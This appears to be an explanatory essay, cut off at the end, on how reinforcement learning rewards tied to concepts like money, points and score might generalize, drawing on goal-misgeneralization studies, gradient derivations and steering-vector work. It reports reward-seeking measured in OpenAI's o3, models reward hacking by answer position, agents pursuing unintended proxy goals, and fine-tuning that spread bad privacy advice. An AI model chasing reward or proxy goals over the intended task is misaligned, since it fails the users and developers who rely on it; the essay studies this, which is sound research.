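# How pretrained concepts such as money, points and score steer what reinforcement learning generalizes

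## What the model brings to reinforcement learning, and the claim at issue

A large language model is a neural network that a developer first trains to predict text and then trains further to act as an assistant. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one kind of further training. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. By then the model has processed a vast amount of writing about money, points, grades, winning and failing, and has formed internal representations of them. Many RL tasks use the same words. For example, a model may run a simulated shop for profit or answer questions for a score. If rewarding behaviour tied to such a word changes behaviour wherever the underlying concept appears, then training on a trading game could alter the advice the model gives a charity.

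### Concepts from text

In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document and learns to assign high probability to what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that accurate prediction can require a lot of knowledge and skill. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs the procedure for long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, it needs some model of what each of them knows and wants. It presumably learns about money in the same way, since representing who is gaining and who is losing makes a page of shop accounts or a poker forum thread easier to predict.

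Fine-tuning is any training of the same network after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers supplied by the developer, whereas in RL it produces its own. Neither seems to replace the concepts learned in pretraining. As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite work with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal state into separate features. A sparse autoencoder fitted to the pretrained model typically still works on the fine-tuned one.

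That internal state consists of activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Many researchers treat a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes two uses for such a direction. One can measure how far the activations on a new text point along it to see how active the concept is, or add it to the activations to push the model towards the concept.

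In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotions by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. In one test of whether the directions followed meaning or wording, they changed only the number of milligrams in a user's report of taking Tylenol for back pain. The activity along the emotion directions shifted as the dose went from safe to dangerous. They studied emotions rather than money or points, in a finished model and without any RL, but they expect the method to work for many other concepts.

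A single fixed direction is still a simplification. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the activations for about 1,000 words moved when a neutral prompt was replaced with one about, for example, typical situations or feelings. Across the models, the most common direction of movement accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation. The movements varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones. That correlation was modest, but it suggests the simplification may be less accurate for abstract concepts such as "profit" and "success".

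### From a score to a change in the weights

In a simulated trading game, for example, the model starts with $1,000 and is prompted to make a high profit on five stocks over twenty trading days. Each day the game prints the prices and the profit so far, and the model replies with an order to buy, sell or hold. At the end, a program called the grader converts the profit into a reward. In other tasks the grader may be a person or a second model. One complete run is a rollout, and the game with its wording and scoring rule is a training environment.

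The training program runs the same game several times. Suppose four rollouts end with profits of $90, $40, $10 and −$20. The average is $30, so the best run beat it by $60 and the worst fell short by $50. This difference from the average is the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common RL method for language models, also divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\sigma_R}$$

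Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$. The best run has an advantage of about +1.48 and the worst about −1.23. The program then changes the network's weights to make the tokens in runs with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in runs with a negative advantage less likely. If all four runs earn the same profit, every advantage is zero and there is no learning signal, which matters for the analysis in *F-GRPO* (2026).

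In this scheme the reward is for the whole run, so a shrewd sale on day 12 and an idle remark on day 3 receive the same credit. Their effects on reward can be distinguished only over many runs.

RL also depends heavily on what the model already does. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded several models for producing one exact film quotation and gave nothing for a near miss. A model that produced the quotation 3.5 percent of the time before training did so 99.9 percent of the time afterwards. Another model never produced it before training, so it earned no reward and still never produced it afterwards. Partial credit for near misses eased this limit, and a model that started at about 0.5 percent reached nearly 50 percent. With all-or-nothing rewards, then, RL strengthens behavior that the model already shows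 after pretraining.

### The reward is not in the text

The quantity that the training program maximizes is, in the notation of Clay and colleagues,

$$U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\, r(x,y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the model's response, $r$ the reward and $c$ a constant. The last term is a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before RL. The model itself is $\pi(y|x)$, a set of probabilities for responses given a prompt. The reward appears in the formula for improving the model and nowhere among the things on which the model's output depends.

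In the trading game, the program computes +1.48 after the run is over and uses it to adjust the weights. The text given to the model includes "profit so far: $90", because the game prints it, but not the +1.48. A developer can print the reward too, but then it reaches the model as more text. A maze experiment by Han and colleagues shows how much the reward and the text can differ. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which examines evidence for good and bad states in language models, reports that one emoji in the maze carried a positive reward and another a negative one. Han and colleagues call them Gold and Mold for convenience, but the models never received either word.

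Alex Turner based his 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, on this distinction. "Reward" sounds like something the trained system is after. Turner suggests "cognition-updater" as a more accurate name, because in policy-gradient training (the family of methods just described) the number makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to give reward whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The update strengthens the computations running in the robot at that moment, which are about trash. No computations about the button were running, so Turner sees no reason why the robot should later try to seize it. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, and he argues that RL does not produce such a system by default.

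Turner argues from examples rather than experiments, and concedes not having yet analysed how starting RL from a pretrained language model changes the situation. This is a large concession because a robot that learns from nothing has no representation of reward at the first button press, whereas a language model has already been trained on textbooks about it. RL could therefore strengthen reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. OpenAI measured a growing tendency of this kind during an RL run of its model o3.

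### What the trading game could teach

Turner makes a second point in the essay that is relevant to the game. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for reaching the goal. Something similar happens in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The models learned to choose answers by position, even though the reward was correct for every question.

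The high-profit runs of the trading game also fit many descriptions. The model made money, won, finished its task and satisfied a grader. It also made certain moves, such as buying early and selling on day 20. It made a number go up, and training could plausibly reinforce the concept of "a high number", since *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that models represent numbers in a highly consistent way from layer to layer. If the simulated market rises on average, the model probably took risks, since volatile stocks are then profitable. Models also appear to represent risk. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) labels internal features with economic topics, including risk aversion, and checks the labels by turning the features up.

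Profit was a convenient measure of good reasoning about markets, and the developer may not have wanted the model to care about it at all. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes this as a common flaw in reward functions, which tend to mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else.

The descriptions agree inside the game, so we can only tell them apart in other situations, such as these three. In the first, a food charity asks the model to divide $1 million between meals, fundraising and a reserve that it may invest. In the second, quiz contestants earn points for right answers, may skip questions, and may stake their points on the last one. In the third, a school sets an exam marked on the German scale, where 1 is the best mark and 6 is the worst, with a deduction for wrong answers.

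| What training strengthened | Charity budget | Quiz with points | School exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cuts meals to build up the reserve | No change, unless points buy something | No change |
| A high number | Raises whichever total is most prominent | Collects points even when they no longer matter | Leans towards a 6 |
| Winning | No change, unless charities compete | Plays safe once in the lead | Aims for a 1 |
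| Risk | Puts the reserve into volatile investments | Stakes everything on the last question | Guesses despite the deduction |
| Finishing the task | Hands in a full budget even if figures are missing | Answers questions it would do better to skip | Leaves no blanks |
| Pleasing the grader | Writes the budget that an assessor would score highest | Gives the answer it expects on the host's card, right or wrong | Writes to the marking scheme |
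| Certain moves in the game | No change | No change | No change |

A real model could well end up with a mixture of these pure cases. Some pairs are also hard to tell apart. Winning and pleasing the grader look the same in most exams, and lead to different answers only if the marking scheme contains a mistake that the model can detect.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this sort on small maze-running agents with no pretraining or language. They used RL to reward an agent for reaching, for instance, a red cross, then offered it pairs of objects it had not met together, so that one object could match the rewarded colour and the other the rewarded shape. Shape usually mattered more. The choices were also fairly orderly, in that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of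 held-out pairs, although training did not require this consistency. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new surroundings.

### The claim in four premises

For the trading game to change how a model treats money in general, four things have to be true.

1. The model has a representation of money that many contexts share.
2. This representation is active in the rewarded rollouts, at the points where the model chooses its action.
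3. The weight update ties the representation to the rewarded action.
4. The tie holds when the concept is active elsewhere, in texts unlike the training tasks.

The result would be concept-level generalization, a change in behaviour that appears outside training wherever the trained concept or a related one is active. The claim is about behaviour in situations unlike those in training, which researchers call "out of distribution".

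The existence of shared representations has the most direct support, though Hu and colleagues caution that these representations shift with context. They are probably active during rollouts whenever the game keeps printing the word "profit". The concept can become a cue for the choice even though the word appears in both winning and losing runs, because the actions in those runs differ. The update makes buying the rising stock more likely and selling it less likely, in both cases while the concept is present.

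The link between concept and action is less certain. Turner guesses, in a footnote, that an update follows existing abstractions more easily. For example, someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals. Brown and Young found something comparable in their agents. When a second training goal shared a feature with the first, the agents came to value the shared feature more and learned less about the new one. But the update might attach to a string of characters rather than to the concept. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that RL can produce gains by making short verbal cues more frequent, where those cues already trigger reasoning in the pretrained model. The paper also reports replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in training text, and treats the result as preliminary evidence that learned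 associations can shape an instruction's effect apart from its meaning. A model might likewise respond to the exact phrase "profit so far" but not to "surplus".

Even if training really does tie the model's behavior to the concept, the effect could be limited to similar contexts. The model might learn to chase profit when the text describes a trading game but still treat a charity's accounts as before. How much an update on one text changes the model's behavior on another depends on how much the two texts have in common inside the network, and there is an exact formula for this.

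### Better trading and remembered trades

Two ordinary effects of training can be mistaken for concept-level generalization, and one is improved skill. Clay and colleagues trained a model on a single competition problem, with partial credit for intermediate steps, and its rate of correct answers rose from about 4 percent to 92 percent. That improvement gives no reason to think that the model now favours anything new. Likewise, a model that has become better at trading might forecast the charity's donations more accurately and still recommend the same number of meals. To keep skill out of the comparison, an experimenter can show the model two budgets with the arithmetic already done and ask which one the charity should adopt.

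A model can also earn reward through memorized behaviour. If the fifth stock always rises on day 3, the model can learn to buy it then without using any concept of money. Shuffling the names and dates reveals this memorization, because the habit then disappears.

A change that passes both checks could still come from the training in general rather than from the word "profit". The natural control is a second copy of the model, trained on the same game with the same rewards, but with a made-up word in place of "profit" and no dollar signs. If both copies tell the charity to hoard its cash after training, the word "profit" did not cause the change.

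## Why an update spreads, and which concept gets the credit

A language model uses the same weights for every text it processes, so an update that makes a profitable trade more likely also changes, at least slightly, what the model writes about charities and exams. In a model with only two actions, we can calculate the size of this side effect exactly.

### The spread in a two-action model

Take one day of the trading game as the context $x$. A list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, describes it, and each number gives the activity of one feature, such as money or the layout of the price table. Every action $a$ has a list of weights $w_a$ of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the action's score, $w_a \cdot \phi(x)$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

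$$\pi_a(x) = \frac{e^{w_a \cdot \phi(x)}}{\sum_b e^{w_b \cdot \phi(x)}}$$

Suppose the model takes action $a$ and the run has advantage $A$. A policy-gradient update then changes the weights of every action $b$ by

$$\Delta w_b = \eta A\,(\mathbf{1}[b=a] - \pi_b)\,\phi(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $\mathbf{1}[b=a]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. Now consider another context $x'$, such as the charity's budget. The score of $b$ there is $w_b \cdot \phi(x')$, so it changes by

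$$\Delta s_b(x') = \eta A\,(\mathbf{1}[b=a] - \pi_b)\;\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two contexts, which is large when the same features are active in both and zero when they share no active features. Because of this overlap, an update can affect the charity case even if the charity never appears in training.

In a numerical example, the two actions are "invest" and "hold", and each starts with probability 0.5. In four rollouts the model invests twice, for a reward of 1 each time, and holds twice, for a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. The learning rate is 0.5, and $\phi(x)$ has length 1, so the game's overlap with itself is 1.

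Each run in which the model invested raises the score of "invest" by 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125 and lowers the score of "hold" by the same amount. The runs in which it held have a negative advantage, so they also raise "invest" and lower "hold" by 0.125 each. After all four runs, the score of "invest" is 1 higher than that of "hold", and the probability of investing is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73 percent.

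| Context | Overlap with the game | "Invest" after one update | "Invest" once the game reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading game | 1 | 73% | 99% |
| Charity budget | 0.6 | 65% | 94% |
| Grammar exercise with the same two verbs | 0.05 | 51% | 56% |

The overlap values are invented. The last column follows because every update is a multiple of $\phi(x)$. The gap between the two scores in the charity's case stays at 60 percent of the gap in the game, no matter how long training lasts.

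The effect of training also depends on how likely the behavior was at the start. If the model initially invests the charity's reserve only 5 percent of the time, one update raises this to 9 percent, and the full training raises it to 45 percent. A test that records only the model's most likely answer would miss both changes.

The overlap is the same in either direction, so training on charity budgets should also affect the trading game. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a similar symmetry for a single training step. An experimenter could use this symmetry as a check.

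### From two actions to a language model

The last layer of a language model has the same form. Its actions are tokens, and their scores are $W\phi(x)$, where the matrix $W$ holds one list of weights per token. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derived how a small RL update on one text changes the probabilities in another. Where the two-action model has a simple overlap, the result has

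$$K(x',x) = \langle\phi(x'),\phi(x)\rangle\, I \;+\; W\,\frac{\partial \phi(x')}{\partial \theta}\left(\frac{\partial \phi(x)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} W^{\top}$$

The first term is the overlap again, and the identity matrix $I$ applies it equally to every token. The second term is there because real training also changes the features. It contains gradients with respect to $\theta$, the weights in the earlier layers that compute $\phi$, and it is large when the same changes to $\theta$ would alter the features of both texts.

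Tomihari also measured how similar the features of different samples were in two small models, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average was 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B. Two texts picked at random overlap about as much as the trading game and the charity do in the invented example, so an overlap of 0.6 would not be evidence that the two share a concept of money. It would be more useful to test whether the charity overlaps with the game more than an arbitrary text does.

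Tomihari proves that if no two contexts have a negative overlap, the first term boosts the rewarded token most, whatever the new context is. For example, rewarding "buy" makes "buy" somewhat more likely everywhere. Tomihari uses this to explain why RL makes models more confident and their answers less varied, and concludes that finer distinctions between contexts must come from the gradient term. An effect that depended on the meaning of "money" would presumably have to come from the gradient term too.

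Some direct evidence that overlap matters comes from RL. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) shows that penalizing wrong answers can leave correct answers barely more likely than before, or even less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives one reason, which is that penalizing a wrong answer also lowers the probability of a right answer with a similar representation. Both results concern answers within the same training tasks, so they don't show how far the effect spreads beyond those tasks.

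The overlaps could also shift during training. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the similarity between examples stayed fairly stable in experiments with handwritten digits. If this is also true of language models under RL, measurements taken before training could help predict where an update will spread.

### The action needs a counterpart

In the formula, each action has its own weights, so training makes "invest" more likely when the money feature is active. This pairing of a concept with an action spreads, but the money feature does not become good or bad in general. If the charity's form offers only "approve" and "reject", a higher score for "invest" does not affect the choice between them.

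A language model may represent approving a risky grant as something like investing. The gradient term allows for this, since it passes through $W$ and can make tokens other than the rewarded one more likely, but it can also make them less likely. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses models that rate a response by the probability they assign to it. Training such a model to prefer one response can lower its rating of another that means much the same, if the two share few tokens. So rewarding "buy" could in principle make "acquire" less likely.

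The pairing may generalize more easily in models that reason in writing before they act. When a model writes "I should maximize profit" before a rewarded action, training reinforces that sentence too, and the model could write it about almost any budget. This is a conjecture, but an experimenter could test it by comparing the model's reasoning before and after training.

### Credit goes to whatever was active

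The update adds a multiple of $\phi(x)$ to the weights, so every active feature gets credit in proportion to its activity, even if it had nothing to do with the reward. In the example, suppose that money accounts for 0.6 of the game's overlap with itself and features specific to this game account for the other 0.4. Only the credit given to money carries over to the charity.

Training on several games shifts credit toward the money features, because they gain from every update, while each game's peculiarities gain mainly from updates on that game. Suppose ten games share the same money features and each has its own peculiarities. By the time the model reaches 99 percent in all ten, the score gap in the charity's case is 94 percent of the gap in the games, up from 60 percent with a single game.

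More games do not help an agent distinguish two features that always occur together. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent started at the left of each level, avoided enemies and obstacles, and earned its only reward by touching a coin. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. When they also let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials in which it got that far. It had learned to move right, which in training worked as well as seeking the coin.

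The agent still picks up some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, hardly more than a baseline agent's 55.50 percent.

A few exceptions in training can break the tie. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when only 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. But in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese near the top right corner, it kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

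Another game from Langosco and colleagues is closer to the trading game, because it includes something useful only as a means. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. The researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. A model trained on profit could similarly pursue money even when it has no use for it.

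### Which features win: Brown and Young's mazes

CoinRun shows that credit can go to the wrong feature, but it doesn't show how to predict which feature will get it. Brown and Young studied that question in their mazes, where every goal has a colour and a shape. The agent's neural network starts from random weights and receives a picture of an 8 × 8 maze. The agent gets a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step.

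Brown and Young used three colours and four shapes, which makes twelve goals, and trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which added 96 agents and brought the total to 108. For the tests they added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects, and used each of the 276 possible pairs as a test environment. They ran every agent for 100 episodes in each environment and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

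Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of score used to rank chess players. The difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent chooses one over the other. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores predicted 89.73 percent of the held-out choices. That figure also covers 190 agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

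Some features were more salient, meaning that the same training made agents prefer them more strongly. Shapes generally outweighed colours, and the cross was the most salient shape. Black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, was the least salient feature. The strength of a preference also depended on which other feature the goal had. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

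An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept pursuing blue things and diamonds, even though the second stage never rewarded it for either.

Established features also blocked the learning of new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. The order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature, with crosses often valued much less if they came second, but it had no strong effect otherwise.

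### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list $w$ of ten numbers and simulates the training on those.

1. A list $\phi$ records which colour and shape an object has. The object's value is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ describes how salient each feature is and how far training on one feature affects another.
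2. When the object is alone in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$.
3. The simulation adjusts $w$ in small steps to make reaching the goal more likely. A bonus for randomness, of strength $\tau$, keeps the agent from becoming certain. A second training stage starts from the $w$ that the first one left behind.
4. An outer loop compares the predictions with the choices of the real agents and adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$. These amount to 57 numbers, which all 298 agents share.

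The simulated training comes to rest when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. With $\phi^{(g)}$ for the goal and $w_0$ for the weights at the start of the stage, the result is

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi^{(g)}\cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi^{(g)}\rVert^2}\; S^{\top}\phi^{(g)}$$

The numerator is how far the goal's current value falls short of the value it needs. The update changes the value of any other object $\phi'$ in proportion to $\phi' \cdot SS^{\top}\phi^{(g)}$. This is the overlap from the two-action model, with more weight on salient features. In the fitted matrix $SS^{\top}$, the entries are 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black.

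We can calculate particular cases from the published matrix. If all values start at zero and the goal is a red cross, a blue cross ends up with 63 percent of the goal's value and a red ring with 25 percent. Blocking occurs because training only has to make up the shortfall in value. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has 42 percent of the value it needs, because it is red. The second stage then changes the weights by only 58 percent of what a fresh agent would need, so the cross gains less. Brown and Young note that this resembles the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which an animal that already expects food when it hears a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

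The method identified the preferred object in 87.71 percent of clear cases in the data Brown and Young used to fit it, or 79.03 percent when they excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted those with two stages far better than chance. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so order effects exist but explain little of the overall variation.

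This suggests that a language model's training before RL could decide which concept gets the credit. If a model already associates winning with bold play, a game about both winning and profit might teach it little about profit. However, the maze results may not carry over to language models, because these agents learned from images, with no language pretraining, and their concepts were ten colours and shapes. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and trained each agent only once.

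Repeating the training can change which feature an agent learns to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it usually followed colour rather than shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the sequence of mazes. When offered a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

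Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this behavior to how the agents receive images. A screen makes yellow from red and green light, and the network receives the two as separate channels. They conclude that an agent learned to find the yellow line mostly through one channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. An agent that relied on green would choose the green line and appear to be choosing by shape. This account is incomplete, because the preference between a red and a green line explained only about half of the variation in the original test. It is still a reason not to name a learned preference after the feature that people notice first.

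### Does the overlap predict anything in language models?

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between overlap and spread in four language models, using supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. In one experiment, the models learned from 1,000 questions and answers in which keeping or sharing data was good advice, for example for researchers who want others to reproduce their work. The test questions covered situations where the same advice would violate people's privacy, such as that of a mobile app's users. The models gave bad answers to between 0.2 and 2.4 percent of these questions before training, and to between 11.9 and 31.2 percent afterwards.

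In the original models, the training questions overlapped with the test questions almost as much as they did with each other. To test whether this overlap was a cause, Bakman and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning while subtracting the average activations of the test questions from those of the training questions. In most settings, the models gave substantially fewer bad answers. They also learned the training answers somewhat less well, which may account for part of the reduction.

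The experiment supports the idea that updates spread through overlap, but it is less clear that the overlap was a concept. Bakman and colleagues built the test questions to resemble the training questions in structure and vocabulary. When they reworded the test questions, the rate of bad answers fell but stayed well above its original level, so shared words explain only part of the effect. Shared structure may explain some of the rest.

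The spread was also narrow, as training on data sharing had little effect on questions about gender equality or physical safety. When Bakman and colleagues mixed 50 good answers about privacy into the 1,000 training examples, the rate of bad answers returned to about its starting level. In terms of the two-action model, these examples teach the model to use features that distinguish an app's users from research data.

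A model seems to tie more of what it learns to these distinguishing features when they are easy to detect. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) examined models that learned from text in two languages, again without RL. Some models read whole words, which identify the language immediately, while others read single characters and had to infer the language from several of them. What the character-based models learned in one language carried over better to the other. By analogy, a trading game with an unmistakable format makes it easy for the model to confine what it learns to that game. Developers can also add such a feature deliberately. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites several studies in which describing a trait in the training prompt made the trait less common elsewhere.

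An update also spreads to a new context only if the model already knows something about that context. In RL experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found no transfer to contexts that were missing from pretraining, but robust transfer when a context made up about 1 percent of the pretraining data. Money is common in pretraining data, so it easily meets this condition.

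### Whether the concept survives training

The two-action model keeps $\phi$ fixed. If RL damaged a language model's concept of money, the model could not use that concept to apply what it had learned to new texts. This kind of damage did occur in some early systems. In *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) trained agents on text adventures, using the small language models ALBERT and RoBERTa to read the descriptions. RL updated the language model's weights in some agents and left them frozen in others.

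In the game *Zork 1*, the representation of "bloody axe" moved towards that of "kitchen" because the two appear in a rewarded sequence early in the game. Agents with altered language models scored lower in training, and lower still when Gruppi and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions or replaced words with synonyms, whereas an agent with a frozen language model kept its score. Here RL tied behaviour to the wording of one game instead of generalizing at the level of concepts.

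These results may not apply to current models, which are far larger and usually train with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that the amount of training also matters. They pretrained small networks on an artificial grammar, then used supervised learning to fine-tune them on text that followed only some of its rules. The networks soon stopped producing the missing rules but could still interpret them. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training, as random noise in the updates accumulated. Similarly, a network trained on English and French stopped writing French within 100 steps of fine-tuning on English alone, and its representations of French deteriorated later.

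Luo and colleagues found that pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values could delay or prevent the loss. They leave RL to future work. If RL behaves the same way, a fairly short run on the trading game would change how the model behaves towards money well before it changed its concept of money.

### The human precedent

People can also transfer what they learn from a rewarded word to related words. Grégoire and Anderson (2019), in *Semantic generalization of value-based attentional priority*, asked 33 people to report the colour of a word and ignore its meaning. Correct answers paid 10 cents for some words, 2 cents for others and nothing for the rest. In a second round without payment, the researchers replaced each word with a close associate, such as "fish" for "tuna" or "time" for "clock". If the effect of rewarding "tuna" carried over to "fish", then "fish" would attract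 attention and slow the answer.

Reward made no reliable difference to response times across the whole group. But the 20 participants who had not noticed which words earned money responded more slowly when the associated word had earned 10 cents than when it had earned nothing. The 13 who had noticed responded faster when it had earned 10 cents. Grégoire and Anderson suggest that these 13 may have suppressed the distracting words, but they advise caution because the group was so small. By contrast, earlier research on fear of electric shocks suggested that generalization might be limited to people who were aware of the pattern.

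The experiment measured attention over fractions of a second, so it provides little evidence about what people would choose. *Social Concepts Simplify Complex Reinforcement Learning* (Hackel and Kalkstein, 2023) provides more relevant evidence. In four online experiments with 577 American adults, people learned to associate reward with social roles such as "helper" and applied that association to new individuals in the same role, even when the roles were unrelated to the task's structure.

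## Concepts as directions: when training acts like a steering vector

In the two-action model, rewarding a trade affects the charity's budget only to the extent that the two texts share features. Training could also spread more simply if a model represents money as a direction in its activations. An update might then push the activations along that direction on every text, even one unrelated to trading. Researchers can do this deliberately by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. In several experiments, a few such vectors reproduced most of what fine-tuning had achieved. The vectors alone are not enough evidence that the fine-tuning strengthened or weakened a concept.

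### Making, applying and reading a steering vector

The usual recipe is a difference of averages, like the one Sofroniew and colleagues used for emotions. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) uses it to find a vector for backtracking, which is when a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. A model writes many solutions, a second model labels the sentences that backtrack, and the vector is

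$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ over } D_+) - \text{mean}(h \text{ over } D)$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, $D_+$ for the passages that backtrack, and $D$ for all passages. One could make a money vector by averaging the activations over texts about money and subtracting the average over similar texts about something else. Other researchers have made vectors for gambling choices and for a "functional welfare axis" said to track how well things are going for the model's goals.

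A vector can also come from training. The researcher freezes the model's weights, starts with a vector of zeros or small random numbers, and adjusts the vector until the model gives the desired answers or earns more reward. This procedure doesn't require the resulting vector to match a concept.

Applying the vector $v$ replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) contrasts this with fine-tuning, which replaces the weights $W$ with $W + \delta W$. Most researchers steer only finished models, though *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also tries steering during training.

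In the two-action model, adding $v$ to the features changes the score of action $b$ to

$$w_b\cdot(\phi(x)+v) = w_b\cdot\phi(x) + w_b\cdot v$$

The extra term does not contain $x$, so the push is the same in every context and the overlap no longer matters. Suppose a vector raises the probability of "invest" from 50 to 99 percent in the trading game. It then also raises it from 50 to 99 percent in the charity's budget and in the grammar exercise, where ordinary training reached only 94 and 56 percent. A charity case that starts at 5 percent ends at 84 percent with the vector, compared with 45 percent after ordinary training.

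Many researchers use the logit lens to find out what a vector means. It treats the vector as the model's final activations and compares it with the last layer's weights for each token. Researchers take the best-matching tokens as the vector's meaning. A common measure of the match is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The logit lens skips every layer after the one where the vector is added, so it can miss what those layers do with it.

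### A vector for caution

The clearest example of training that acts like a steering vector is in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* by Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025). They used supervised fine-tuning, not RL, to train Google's open model Gemma 3 12B on choices between a risky and a safe option in various invented scenarios. The right answer was always the risky option in one version of the training data and always the safe option in another, but the options weren't labelled as risky or safe. Afterwards the models could identify themselves as risky or safe, although they had been trained only to make choices.

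Wang and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the simplest case, the add-on consists of two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$. When a layer receives the input $z$, the add-on adds $b\,(a\cdot z)$ to the layer's output. This addition is always along the direction $b$, and only its size and sign depend on the text. Wang and colleagues used a larger version that could have combined 64 directions differently on every text.

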